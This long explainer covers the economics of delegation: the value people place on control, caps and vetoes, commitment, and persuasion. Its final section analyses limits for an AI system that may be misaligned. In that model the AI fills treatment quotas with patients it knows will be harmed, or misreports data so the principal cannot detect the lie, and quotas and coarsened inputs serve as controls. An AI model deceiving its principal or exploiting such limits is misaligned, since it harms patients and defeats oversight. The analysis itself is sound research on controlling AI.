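The method measures everything that comes with the right to decide, including any regret she expects to feel after giving it up, but it doesn't show which of these she is paying for. According to *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that people want to keep control even when it leaves them materially worse off.

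In a simpler experiment, reported in *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. They separately asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Given these beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of cases if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Someone willing to give up 10 percent would be indifferent between betting on her own answer with a 54 percent chance of being right and betting on her partner's with a 60 percent chance.

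Asking participants about their beliefs matters because people also overrate themselves. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, from 2012, participants chose to rely on themselves 20 percent more often than they would have if they wanted only money and judged the odds correctly. Overconfidence could explain some of this difference, but 34 percent of it could come only from a wish for control. An experiment that ignored beliefs could therefore exaggerate that wish about threefold.

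A control premium of 8 to 15 percent is too small to fully explain the Zurich results. It could explain why a principal would pass up the predicted 10 percent gain from delegating in the 35/20 version, but principals who kept control in that version earned about 31 percent less than those who delegated. Either principals value control more when an agent can overrule them, or many also misjudged how much they would gain by delegating.

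### What people are paying for

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) uses experiments in France and Japan to separate three possible motives for wanting control: power, independence from others, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control, and only self-reliance explained a significant part of it.

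The quiz bets fit this result. A person who bets on herself gains no authority over her partner and only makes her earnings depend on her own answer. Experimenters can also rule out a wish for power by having a computer program play the agent. A principal who still pays to keep the decision must want something else from it, since she has nobody to dominate.

People's willingness to delegate to machines depends on why they value deciding. Someone who enjoys power over people should hand decisions to software without regret, but someone who wants to rely on herself should be as reluctant to delegate to software as to a person. *Don't patronize me!* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could alter the result slightly. The paper interprets this as a desire to have had a hand in the outcome.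 It also cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel whose participants preferred that other people not affect their payoffs.

If a small influence is enough, granting it may add little to the expected loss. Suppose losses are squared, an algorithm's errors average zero, and a user may move each prediction by up to 0.02 for reasons unrelated to those errors. Her changes add at most 0.0004 to the expected loss. In the standard example, the expected loss from deciding with no information is 0.0833. If a firm allows no changes, its staff may ignore the algorithm, which would increase the loss far more.

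### What a taste for control changes in the theory

The theory correctly predicts when principals give up more control. In Zurich, they delegated more than twice as often when delegating paid. In Amsterdam, they set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But a theory that treats control only as a means to an end is wrong about how much control they give up. We can correct this error by adding to the principal's loss a penalty for giving up control.

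That cost changes which agents she delegates to. Suppose that in the standard example it equals 0.01, about an eighth of her loss from deciding alone. She then delegates only if the best cap improves on the best cheap talk by more than that:

| Bias | Loss with cheap talk | Loss with the best cap | Gain from the cap | Does she delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | No |
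| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0087 | 0.0222 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0747 | 0.0087 | No |

The principal does not delegate to the most biased agents or to her closest allies, because an ally's advice is already good enough. With this cost, she delegates when the bias is between about 0.035 and 0.39. A principal who consults a trusted deputy on everything but lets him decide nothing may therefore be acting consistently, even though under the standard theory she would give him the most freedom.

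Delegating to an informed agent also seems especially likely to cause regret. In the standard example, the principal can work out the state from any action below the cap, so she sees exactly what she would have done instead. The Zurich sessions without search or recommendations suggest that she could reduce regret by not reviewing individual decisions. She would also be less tempted to interfere, but slower to notice when an agent is more biased or less competent than she thought.

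Whether it is a mistake to keep control at a loss depends on who bears the loss. An investor who enjoys managing her own savings and earns less as a result is giving up her own money for something she wants. But when a manager keeps control because she enjoys deciding, the firm loses money, and in the 35/20 version the agents did too. A firm's owners therefore have a reason to set how much discretion each level of staff gets, instead of letting every manager choose how much to delegate.

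## What stops the principal from changing the rule after the report?

A list of permitted actions is useful to the agent only if the principal still respects it after he has chosen. Within a firm, the principal can usually overrule the agent because the owners keep the formal right to decide. Alonso and Matouschek quote Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's 1999 remark that delegated decision rights are "loaned, not owned".

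### Where the temptation lies

Under the best cap in the standard example, the principal has no wish to revise the action when the agent chooses the cap itself, so she loses nothing by enforcing the limit. It is harder for her to leave his choices below the cap alone, because each one reveals the state, and correcting the action would then reduce her loss by b², or 0.01 at b = 0.1.

If the agent expects the principal to change the rule after his report, the game becomes cheap talk again, and at b = 0.1 the principal's expected loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0308.

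The principal never gains more than b² by overruling the agent, so she will keep to the cap if overruling him also causes her a loss of at least b². When b = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 is enough. When b = 0.3, the loss has to be 0.09, which is more than she would lose on average by deciding without him.

### Repeated dealings

The principal may keep to the rule to avoid getting worse advice later. Alonso and Matouschek model a principal who faces a long series of agents, each only once. Everyone learns the state after each decision, so later agents know whether she overruled an earlier one. If she ever does, they tell her only what they would under cheap talk.

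Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to a loss at the next decision compared with the same loss now. Overruling gains her b² once. From the next decision on, it costs her the difference between her loss under cheap talk and her loss under the cap, and the weights on those later decisions add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). She keeps her word if

b² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (loss under cheap talk − loss under the cap).

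| Bias | Gain from overruling once | Cost at each later decision | Smallest δ at which she keeps the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0222 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0293 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0087 | 0.95 |

The principal can sustain trust most easily with an agent whose preferences are close to hers. As the agent's bias shrinks, she can get good advice without trust, so she loses less by breaking her word, but her gain from breaking it shrinks faster.

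The more often the principal needs advice, the less patient she has to be to keep to the cap. If she discounts the future by a tenth each year, she keeps to it at b = 0.1 as long as a decision comes up at least every eleven years. At b = 0.3, a decision has to come up at least every two years.

The condition also requires later agents to find out when she overrules someone. If they notice only half the time, the smallest δ at b = 0.1 rises from 0.31 to 0.47. It further assumes that all decisions matter equally. If one decision counts ten times as much as the usual ones, overruling gains her 0.1, and she resists only if δ is at least 0.82. So a principal who has kept her word for years on routine matters may still break it on an important one, and a sensible agent will expect that.

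A principal who is too impatient to keep to the cap can still make a credible promise. At b = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, she could let the agent choose between just two actions, 0.19 and 0.65. He picks 0.19 in states below 0.12 and 0.65 otherwise. She would prefer 0.06 in the low states and 0.56 in the high ones, but overriding him gains her at most 0.13², or 0.0169, and loses her later advice worth 0.0172. Her expected loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 if the agent did not trust her and 0.054 under the cap.

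Alonso and Matouschek prove that a principal who can't resist a gain of b² can't do better than a short list of this kind, because an agent who revealed the exact state would always be overruled. They suggest that a dean who lets a department make two junior offers or one senior offer, but not three junior ones, may be using such a list. They also predict that investments will come in fewer distinct sizes in firms whose top managers care little about the future, for instance because they change jobs often.

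### A default and a veto

A principal with no future dealings to protect can instead restrict what she can do after hearing the agent. The comparison of vetoes with full delegation showed that a veto with a default of 0.9 reproduces the best cap at b = 0.1, and she accepts moderate proposals because she prefers them to the default. Mylovanov (2008), in *Veto-based delegation*, proves that this works more generally and calls it the veto-power principle. She still has to commit to the default and to having almost no other control over the decision.

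The second requirement is strict. Suppose she could also replace a proposal with 0.5. If the agent proposed 0.6, she would infer that the state was 0.5 and choose 0.5 instead. She would do the same with any proposal between 0.5 and 0.7. He would foresee this and stop proposing what he wants. An earlier version of the article, Mylovanov's *Veto-Based Delegation* (2004), shows for a constant bias and evenly spread states that, of the actions she means to allow, only the highest may be among her fallback options.

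The method can also fail if the direction of the bias changes. In one of Mylovanov's examples, the agent wants θ/2 + 1/4 in state θ, which is too high for the principal in low states and too low in high ones. Suppose she wants to let him choose anything between 1/3 and 2/3. If the default is 1/3, she vetoes proposals slightly above it, because they come from states near 1/6. If it is 2/3, she vetoes proposals slightly below it. No other default works either. The failure does little harm here, because letting him choose freely is better for her, and a default of 1/2 achieves that. Mylovanov shows that a suitable default exists for every list she might want exactly when the agent's bias never switches from upward to downward as the state rises.

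A veto also depends more on shared expectations than a list does, because the same default can usually support several equilibria. But with a veto, the principal has to specify only one action in advance, the default. Mylovanov quotes Justice White, who argued in 1983 that without a veto Congress would have to write laws for endless special circumstances or hand its lawmaking to agencies.

White was dissenting in *INS v. Chadha*, in which the Supreme Court held that the legislative veto was unconstitutional. Congress later developed fast-track review procedures as a substitute. So the law may bar the principal from using a device that would solve her problem.

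### Procedures that forbid amendment

Legislatures use a version of the veto that avoids this objection because it applies to their own committees. Under an *open rule*, the full chamber may amend a committee's bill. Under a *closed rule*, the chamber must either pass the bill as written or keep the status quo. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that a chamber can gain from the closed rule because committees know more than the full chamber about a bill's consequences.

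In the equilibrium described in the reading notes *Gilligan Krehbiel (1987)* (2010), the chamber can infer extreme states exactly from the bill, and in those states it still passes the committee's favourite version because the status quo would be worse. In the remaining states the bill conveys only rough information. The earlier example of a veto with a default of 0.5 has the same pattern.

An open rule amounts to cheap talk, so in that example forbidding amendments halves the chamber's expected loss. A status quo of 0.9 would lower it further, but a chamber usually inherits the status quo from earlier laws and can't pick the most useful one.

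The closed rule helps only if members can't drop it after reading the bill. If a majority can suspend the rule whenever it wants to amend a bill, the committee will write its bills as though the rule were open.

### Handing over the decision

The principal can also transfer the decision outright, for example to an outside contractor, so that she no longer has the right to overrule it. This gives the agent full discretion unless a court would enforce a limit. When the agent's bias is small, full discretion leaves her only slightly worse off than the best cap would, so the transfer suits a one-off decision with such an agent. Alonso and Matouschek show that outsourcing can be best only if her power to commit is weak enough, because a principal whom agents trust can offer them the same freedom within a limit.

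The principal can sometimes give up part of the decision. In *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, Alonso (2009) considers a principal who can commit only to which party controls each of two activities. For example, a firm's headquarters might control spending on information technology while a division controls the variety of its own products. Each activity makes the other more profitable, and the division always wants more of both than headquarters does.

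When the division reports good conditions, headquarters knows that the division will also expand its range generously, which makes extra technology worth buying. Moving towards what the division wants is therefore in headquarters' own interest, so the division has less reason to exaggerate. Alonso finds that sharing control can be best when the conflict is mild and the agent is tempted to overstate. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse, and one party should control both.

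Delegating a decision can bind the principal more tightly than she intended. Under the American doctrine of apparent authority, she may be liable for what an agent does in her name even if she never permitted it. Mylovanov cites a 1982 case in which a member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to drive the company out of business, and the Supreme Court held the society liable. The society then required someone uninvolved to approve every opinion. This veto replaced a list of permitted actions that outsiders couldn't see.

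If the principal can't transfer the right to decide, she can arrange to learn of the agent's choice only after it takes effect. For example, an investor might let her adviser trade within a limit and read only the annual statement. This is the same idea as the clerk who kept the file from the judge, but here the choice itself must be hidden, because under a cap it reveals the state. Reversing the choice afterwards must also lower her payoff by at least b², since otherwise learning of it late only delays the correction.

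### When the rule meets a case nobody foresaw

Each of these devices also stops the principal from making changes that both parties would welcome. Suppose b = 0.3 and she has set the best cap, 0.7, but in 5 percent of cases an unforeseen event makes 1.5 the right action. Her loss under the cap is then 0.64 in those cases, and her expected loss rises from 0.054 to 0.083, still slightly below the 0.090 she would lose with no limit.

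If she had known what the emergency would require, she could have added one action to the list, so high that the agent wouldn't choose it in ordinary states. She can't do that for events she hasn't imagined. She also can't lift the cap whenever he reports an emergency, because he would report one in many ordinary states too.

An *escape clause* lets the agent exceed the limit if a check confirms that he has good reason to. Suppose a check reveals the state and lowers the principal's payoff by 0.2, and that if it confirms an emergency, she takes the action she thinks is right.

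| Rule | When the agent asks for a check | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.7, no exceptions | Never | 0.083 |
| Cap of 0.7, with a penalty for unjustified requests | Emergencies | 0.061 |
| Cap of 0.7, no penalty | Emergencies and all ordinary states above 0.7 | 0.110 |
| Cap of 1, no penalty | Emergencies | 0.078 |

The penalty in the second row might be an action of 0, which the agent would hate. But after a check has shown that the state is 0.9, the principal would hate it too, so he may doubt that she would carry it out. If the threat isn't credible, she takes the right action after every check, and he requests one whenever the cap is more than 0.3 below the action he wants. With a cap of 0.7, all those checks leave her worse off than having no escape clause. She has to raise the cap until he reports only emergencies, which removes most of the benefit.

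In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), Marina Halac and Pierre Yared study this trade-off in a general model of delegation to an agent who wants higher actions than the principal does. A cap with an escape clause is the best rule if the cost of checking is low enough. At higher costs, the best rule may be to check only intermediate requests. But a principal who can't commit to inefficient actions after a check should still use the cap with the escape clause. They relate the result to capital budgets in firms and to limits on government deficits.

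An escape clause also requires the principal to commit to checking. Under a cap of 1, every request for a check is genuine, so she is tempted to save the 0.2 and take the agent's word. Once he expects that, he will also claim an emergency in the highest ordinary states. Giving the checks to an auditor she can't call off would remove the temptation, but she would have to pay for checks that never catch anyone.

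## Who should commit, the party with the information or the party with the decision?

Every device that holds the principal to her rule has a drawback, so the two parties might do better if the agent made the promise instead. In the standard example, he would promise full disclosure, and she would lose nothing while he would lose b². If she commits to her best cap instead, she loses b² − 4b³/3. He gets his favourite action except in the highest states, where the action falls short of it by up to 2b, so his expected loss is 8b³/3.

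| Who commits | Principal's loss, b = 0.1 | Agent's loss, b = 0.1 | Principal's loss, b = 0.4 | Agent's loss, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0833 | 0.2433 |
| The agent, to full disclosure | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| The principal, to the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.0027 | 0.0747 | 0.1707 |

At b = 0.1, each side does better when the other commits, because the side that doesn't commit makes the final choice. If the agent commits to revealing the state, the principal picks her favourite action, and if the principal commits to a list of allowed actions, the agent picks his favourite from it.

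The agent can't raise the average action by committing to vaguer reports. The principal chooses the average of the states that fit his report, so her average action equals the average state whatever he discloses. His loss from the bias is therefore always b², and any vagueness adds to that loss.

Each party would therefore rather wait for the other to commit, though it would commit if it were sure that the other wouldn't. But when b is above 3/8, the cap is so tight that both parties prefer the agent to make the promise.

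### An agent who gains from vagueness

In the standard example, the agent promises full disclosure because his favourite action rises one for one with the state θ. Suppose instead that it rises by α for each unit of θ. If the principal responds to a report with the average state m, the agent's squared loss contains the terms m² − 2αmθ. Among the states that lead to the same report, θ averages m, so these terms average (1 − 2α)m². The average of the other terms doesn't depend on how much he discloses. More disclosure spreads out the principal's actions and so raises the average of m², which helps the agent if α is above one half and hurts him if it is below.

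The timid adviser, who wants 0.35 + 0.3θ, has an α of 0.3. If he could commit, he would promise to say nothing. The investor would then always choose 0.5, so she would lose 0.0833 and he would lose 0.0075. If she commits instead to the list of 0.25 and 0.75, she loses 0.0208 and he loses 0.0325. Each side therefore does better here when it is the one that commits.

The investor may not need her promise. If the adviser tells her whether the state is below or above one half, she would choose 0.25 or 0.75 anyway, so cheap talk can produce the same outcome. Committing to the list only rules out the equilibrium the adviser would prefer, in which he says nothing.

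The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the judge commits to a rule for acting on reports she can't verify, he sends whichever report leads to conviction most often. Her verdict is then unrelated to guilt, and she is right at most 70 percent of the time, which she could achieve by acquitting everyone. Her gain from a strict standard of proof depended on seeing how he had designed the investigation. If the prosecutor commits instead, she is still right no more than 70 percent of the time.

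An agent who wants the same decision in every state can also gain by informing the principal. Suppose a broker's commission equals the square of the share that an investor puts into a fund. He always wants her to invest more, so without commitment she learns nothing from him, and she can't change that by committing to a decision rule. But his commission averages 0.25 if she always invests one half, and 0.33 if her investment follows the state. He would therefore commit to full disclosure, and both would gain.

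| Agent | Does his favourite action vary with the state? | Does he gain if the principal is better informed? | Whose promise helps the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with a bias of 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Either, but his helps more |
| Timid adviser | Yes, but weakly | No | Only hers, and talk can do as well |
| Broker | No | Yes | Only his |
| Prosecutor | No | Only up to a point | Neither |

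The principal's promise works by letting the agent choose, so it helps her only if his choices vary with the state in a way that suits her. It is therefore useless if their interests are directly opposed. The agent's promise helps her only if he benefits from her knowing more.

### When both sides can commit

If the judge can see how the investigation works, she and the prosecutor both have something to commit to. In that case, whoever commits first has an advantage, unlike in the standard example at b = 0.1. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that the literature on persuasion has mixed up the sender's advantage from knowing the state with the advantage from making the first proposal.

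Their payoffs fit a school that recommends students to an employer. One third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, and the school gains 1 from every hire. If the school recommends all the strong students and a share x of the weak ones, and the employer hires everyone recommended, then per student

- the school gets (1 + 2x)/3,
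- the employer gets (1 − 2x)/3.

A school that commits first sets x at one half, the highest share at which the employer will still hire. The school gets 2/3 and the employer gets nothing. An employer that commits first can refuse to hire anyone unless x is zero, and each side then gets 1/3. The school has the same information in both cases, so half of the 2/3 it gets by committing first comes from moving first. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the sender's leverage to making the first proposal.

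They expect repeated dealings to weaken this advantage, because an employer can refuse to hire for a while to press for stricter recommendations. To test this, they had language models play such games, with each model told to be rational and self-interested. Only two of the five models came close enough to the known solutions of simpler games to qualify. With one of them, OpenAI's o3, a side that always made the proposals averaged 0.66. When the two sides took turns, the side whose proposal was accepted averaged 0.49, about halfway between an equal split and taking everything. Each average comes from twelve runs. The experiment shows how these models work out the game, but it is weak evidence about how schools and employers would bargain.

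### Equivalent problems with different outcomes

Within a single game, the two kinds of commitment generally lead to different outcomes. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk proved that restricting an agent's information is equivalent to restricting his discretion, but their equivalence connects two games with different payoffs.

In their example, an agent makes the decision and wants the action to equal the state, which is uniform between 0 and 1. If he doesn't know the state and the principal tells him only whether it is above 1/3, he takes the average of the remaining possible states, which is 2/3 if it is above and 1/6 if it isn't. If he knows the state but may take only those two actions, he picks the one nearer to the state, so he switches at 5/12, halfway between them. When the state is 0.4, he takes 2/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

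A principal can get the agent to switch at 1/3 by controlling his information, but not by controlling his actions. She can get him to switch at 5/12 only by controlling his actions.

The equivalence exchanges the roles of actions and states. The cap of 0.9 in the standard example corresponds to a disclosure policy in the following game. A head office knows the amount s that a branch should spend, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The branch manager decides how much to spend. He wants to spend 0.1 less than s and can't spend more than 1. Head office commits to a rule for what it tells him about s.

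Head office does best to reveal s exactly up to 0.9, and above that to say only that s is higher than 0.9. The manager then spends the full 1. If s is between 0.9 and 1.1, this is closer to s than what he would spend if he knew s. If s is above 1.1, he would spend 1 anyway. Head office stops revealing s at 0.9, the same number at which the investor stops her adviser.

In this second game, the informed party commits, and the other party wants less than it does. So the equivalence doesn't show what would happen if the investor's adviser committed; that result is in the first table.

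Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove the equivalence through a third problem. Suppose a shop offers a buyer a menu of tests, each showing whether a product's quality is above some cut-off. The buyer chooses one test and buys if the product passes. Choosing a cut-off from the menu is like choosing an action from a list. But the buyer would make the same decision after seeing the results of all the tests, which together place the quality in one interval of a partition. The same menu therefore works both as a list of actions and as a disclosure policy.

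The 2025 *Econometrica* version extends the equivalence to monotone rules that involve chance. A disclosure policy without chance is monotone if it either reveals each state or groups it with neighbouring states. School grades usually have this form, because students would object to and exploit a policy that gave better grades for worse work. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk also show that the equivalence does not require monotonicity in the linear case, which includes squared losses.

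The equivalence lets researchers solve a problem of one kind with the tools for the other. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use a result about persuasion to find the best way to regulate a monopolist when only the monopolist knows its costs. With linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the best regulation is a price cap, which is higher if the firm may leave the market.

### When the agent's promise is worth nothing to him

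An agent never loses by being able to commit, since he could always promise to do what he would have done anyway. Kamenica and Lin show that, for almost all preferences, he gains nothing exactly when one of his best promises assigns a single message to each state. The prosecutor's best investigation randomly assigns different messages to innocent defendants, so he gains from being able to commit.

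In the example with the four states 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, suppose that the principal can choose only those four actions. An agent with a bias below 1/8 is honest without any promise. An agent with a bias of 3/16 would like to claim that the state is 1/4 when it is 0.

If the informed party could commit, he wouldn't promise complete honesty, because he could gain by sometimes reporting 1/4 when the state is 0. Suppose he promises to do so in one tenth of those cases. On hearing 1/4, the principal then expects a state of 0.227 on average, and 1/4 is still her best available action. If any promise without chance left him with a lie he would like to tell, he could improve it in the same way, by adding that lie occasionally. So if his best promise doesn't involve chance, he would keep it without being bound.

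The result requires finite numbers of states and actions. In the standard example, the agent's best promise is full disclosure, with one message for each state, but at b = 0.1 the promise is still worth 0.0308 to him. The principal in that example can adjust her action by any amount, so even a rare lie changes how she responds to the report.

Kamenica and Lin also calculate how often the agent's commitment has no value if preferences are drawn at random. With two actions and many states, this holds for about a quarter of all preferences. With three actions, the share is about 1 in 27, and it keeps shrinking as the number of actions grows. Real preferences aren't random draws, so these shares mainly show that the result covers more than the extreme cases of full agreement and full conflict.

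The result applies to a school that grades students for employers. If the school gains by committing to a grading policy, its best policy gives different grades to some students who are alike in every relevant respect. Commitment would still have value if such differences were banned. A prosecutor who had to treat all innocent defendants alike would choose an investigation that revealed everything, and would still win 30 percent of cases, compared with none without commitment.

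The agent's promise also has to cover investigations that the other side can't see. Suppose the prosecutor announces an investigation that incriminates 3/7 of innocent defendants, but he can secretly repeat it once when it points to innocence. He then incriminates 67 percent of the innocent, and the probability of guilt given incriminating evidence falls to 0.39. A judge who expects this acquits everyone. If she knew that he had two attempts, he could design each one to incriminate 24 percent of the innocent, which would bring the total back to 3/7.

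*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies senders who choose which results to show, and finds a similar pattern. It proves that the sender gets as much as with full commitment unless two conditions hold: the receiver is unsure how many further experiments the sender can run, and the sender's best promise is worth more to him than full disclosure. The prosecutor meets the second condition, because full disclosure would halve his convictions.

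### Limiting what the agent learns

A principal who can't trust either promise may be able to control what the agent finds out. Maxim Ivanov's *Informational control and organizational design* shows that talk is then better than delegation, reversing Dessein's ranking. An agent with bias b = 0.1 reports honestly if he learns only which quarter of the range contains the state. Fifths also work, but only barely. His favourite action is then exactly halfway between the action that follows a truthful report and the one that follows the next higher report, so he gains nothing by lying.

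With fifths, the principal loses 0.0033, less than half her loss under the best cap. The agent loses 0.0133, which is five times his loss under the cap and more than he would lose if he promised full disclosure. In the standard example, equal intervals of a suitable width beat the best cap for every bias up to 1/4. When the bias is above 1/4, an agent who must choose between two reports always sends the higher one, so the principal learns nothing.

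Ivanov finds that controlling the agent's information and delegating to him can be complements or substitutes, depending on how far the principal can limit his choices. Suppose b = 0.3, the agent learns only whether the state is below or above one half, and he may choose only 0.3 or 0.8. If the state is in the lower half, he wants 0.55, which is equally far from both actions, and we can assume he takes 0.3. If it is in the upper half, he takes 0.8. The principal's loss is 0.0233, compared with 0.0540 under the best cap and 0.0833 if she controls only his information.

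This arrangement depends on the agent being unable to observe the state more precisely. At b = 0.3, an agent who could see the exact state would choose 0.8 whenever the state was above 0.25, and the principal's loss would rise to 0.067. A firm may be able to give an analyst only rounded figures, but it can't easily keep an expert from learning about his own field.

### Promises to pay

The parties can also commit to payments instead of reports or actions. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) lets them promise payments that depend on the action and the state, so someone has to verify the state afterwards. A shopkeeper might promise a refund if a product is defective, and a customer might promise a technician a tip for a successful repair. Either side may also promise to destroy money. They make these promises before anyone knows the state, and then communicate by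 cheap talk.

The order in which they commit affects both the best and the worst equilibrium. Geffner uses two games to show this, each with two equally likely states. The agent's payoff comes first:

| State | Game 1, action 0 | Game 1, action 1 | Game 2, action 0 | Game 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| R | 4, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

The next table gives the two parties' combined payoff in equilibrium. The ranges for when the principal commits first follow from Geffner's formulas for games with two actions.

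| Who commits to payments | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 2.5 |
| The agent, then the principal | 6 | 2.5 |
| The principal, then the agent | 2 to 6 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Both at once | 5 or less in the worst case, 6 in the best | At most 2.5 |

In the first game, action 0 gives the larger combined payoff in both states, and the parties choose it without any payments, so promises can only lower that payoff. If both commit at once, the agent may promise to destroy 5, and the principal to destroy 12, if the principal takes action 0 in state R. Both then prefer action 1 in that state, so neither destroys any money, but their combined payoff falls to 5. Neither gains by withdrawing its promise alone, because the principal would then stop listening to the agent.

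Geffner proves that when the agent commits first, the combined payoff is never below that of taking the best single action in every state. The agent can compensate the principal for taking that action, and can promise to destroy enough money after any other action to leave no doubt about which action he prefers.

In the second game, the two parties disagree in both states, and their combined payoff is highest if the principal always takes the agent's favourite action. She won't do this without being paid, since she can get 1 on average by ignoring him. Suppose she first promises to destroy a large sum if she ever takes her own favourite action. The agent then promises to pay her 1.25 each time she takes his. He keeps 1.75 on average, and both are better off than without commitments. If he promised nothing, she would ignore his messages, and he would get 1.5.

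When the principal commits first, an equilibrium with the highest possible combined payoff always exists, for any finite number of actions. But she can't be sure of reaching it. Geffner shows that with payments alone, the most she can guarantee herself is what she would get by ignoring the agent. It therefore makes sense for the principal to go first if the parties can agree on which equilibrium to play, and for the agent to go first otherwise.

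Payments can also replace a promise about disclosure. Suppose the prosecutor can't commit to an investigation but can commit publicly to a lottery whose result only he sees. With probability 4/7, he must pay a large fine if the judge convicts an innocent defendant, and otherwise he pays nothing. He then learns whether the defendant is guilty and makes a recommendation.

The prosecutor always recommends convicting the guilty, and recommends convicting an innocent defendant only when no fine applies, which happens 3/7 of the time. These probabilities are the same as in his best investigation, so the judge follows his recommendations and convicts 60 percent of defendants. Geffner proves that such lotteries give the agent exactly what he could achieve by committing to disclosure. The prosecutor never pays the fine, but the threat works only if someone establishes after the trial whether the defendant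 was guilty.

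## How should limits be set for an AI system that may be misaligned?

The caps, quotas and fines described so far suit cases where the principal knows at least roughly what the agent wants. With an AI system, she may not know whether it serves her aims at all. In recent formal work, a system is *aligned* if it pursues her objective and *misaligned* if it pursues a conflicting one. The question is how much she should leave to the system when she can't tell which it is.

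### A quota on treatments

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. The principal gains 1 for each treated patient who benefits, loses 1 for each who is harmed, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. She knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. The AI may be able to tell who would benefit from the treatment by using further data, such as scans or clinical notes. The principal fixes the share of each group that will be treated, and the AI picks the patients.

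Suppose 40 percent of a group of patients would benefit from a treatment. Without the AI, the principal should treat nobody, which yields 0. With a quota of 40 percent, an aligned AI can pick exactly the patients who would benefit, which yields 0.4, but a misaligned AI can fill the quota with patients who wouldn't, which yields −0.4.

If 70 percent of patients benefit, her best choice without the AI is to treat everyone, which yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a quota of 70 percent, an aligned AI can raise this to 0.7. A misaligned AI can treat the 30 percent whom the treatment harms, but it has to fill the rest of the quota with patients who benefit, so the result is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

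The principal can gain or lose up to 0.4 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Fudenberg and Liang prove that if quotas are the only limit, no quota in any group can make the possible gain larger than the possible loss. To risk less, the principal can move the quota towards what she would do without the AI, treating fewer than 40 percent of the first group or more than 70 percent of the second. This reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. If she gives the worst case more than half the weight in her decision, she should not use the AI.

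A quota is still better than no limit. In an earlier version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) had the AI report how the data relate to the benefit, and the principal treated everyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least one half. In the group where 40 percent benefit, a misaligned AI could claim that two thirds of a particular 60 percent of patients benefit and that none of the others do. This matches the known average, so the principal can't detect the lie. She treats that 60 percent, and if none of them benefit, her payoff is −0.6.

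The grading curve in the earlier example gave the school a much stronger guarantee, because even a very generous teacher ranked the students correctly. A misaligned AI may rank the patients in reverse order, in which case a quota only limits the damage.

### Why the limits on inputs are one-sided

The principal can improve the odds by also limiting what the AI's data can reveal, for example by withholding some variables or making them coarser. In the model, she sets a minimum and maximum for the chance of benefit that the data can indicate for any patient.

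Suppose that, in the group where 40 percent benefit, the data can identify patients who are certain to benefit but can never put a patient's chance below one quarter. At most 20 percent of patients can then be identified as certain to benefit, which leaves the other 80 percent with a chance of one quarter. With a quota of 20 percent, an aligned AI treats the certain cases and yields 0.2. A misaligned AI picks from the others, but a quarter of those patients benefit anyway, so it yields 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1.

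| Arrangement for a group in which 40% benefit | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The AI decides, no limits | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Quota of 40% | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Quota of 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Quota of 20%, data never put the chance below 1/4 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Quota of 30%, data keep the chance between 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The last row shows why she shouldn't add an upper limit. If the data can't identify patients who are certain to benefit, the patients with good prospects form a larger group with a lower chance of benefit. An aligned AI then needs a bigger quota to reach them all and achieves less with it. A misaligned AI can abuse the bigger quota. A lower limit, by contrast, directly protects the patients a misaligned AI would pick.

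The limit reverses for groups in which most patients benefit. There the AI helps by finding the few patients to leave out, so the limit should allow data showing that the treatment will harm a patient, but not data showing that it will certainly help. If 70 percent benefit and the data never put the chance of benefit above three quarters, the AI may leave out one patient in fifteen. The principal then gets 0.467 at best and 0.367 at worst, compared with 0.4 without the AI.

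The more cautious the principal is, the stricter the limit should be. In the group where 40 percent benefit, she should set no lower limit if she gives the worst case a weight of 0.3 or less. As the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.83, the limit should rise from 0 to 0.4, at which point the data provide no information and the AI has no role.

### Which groups to delegate first

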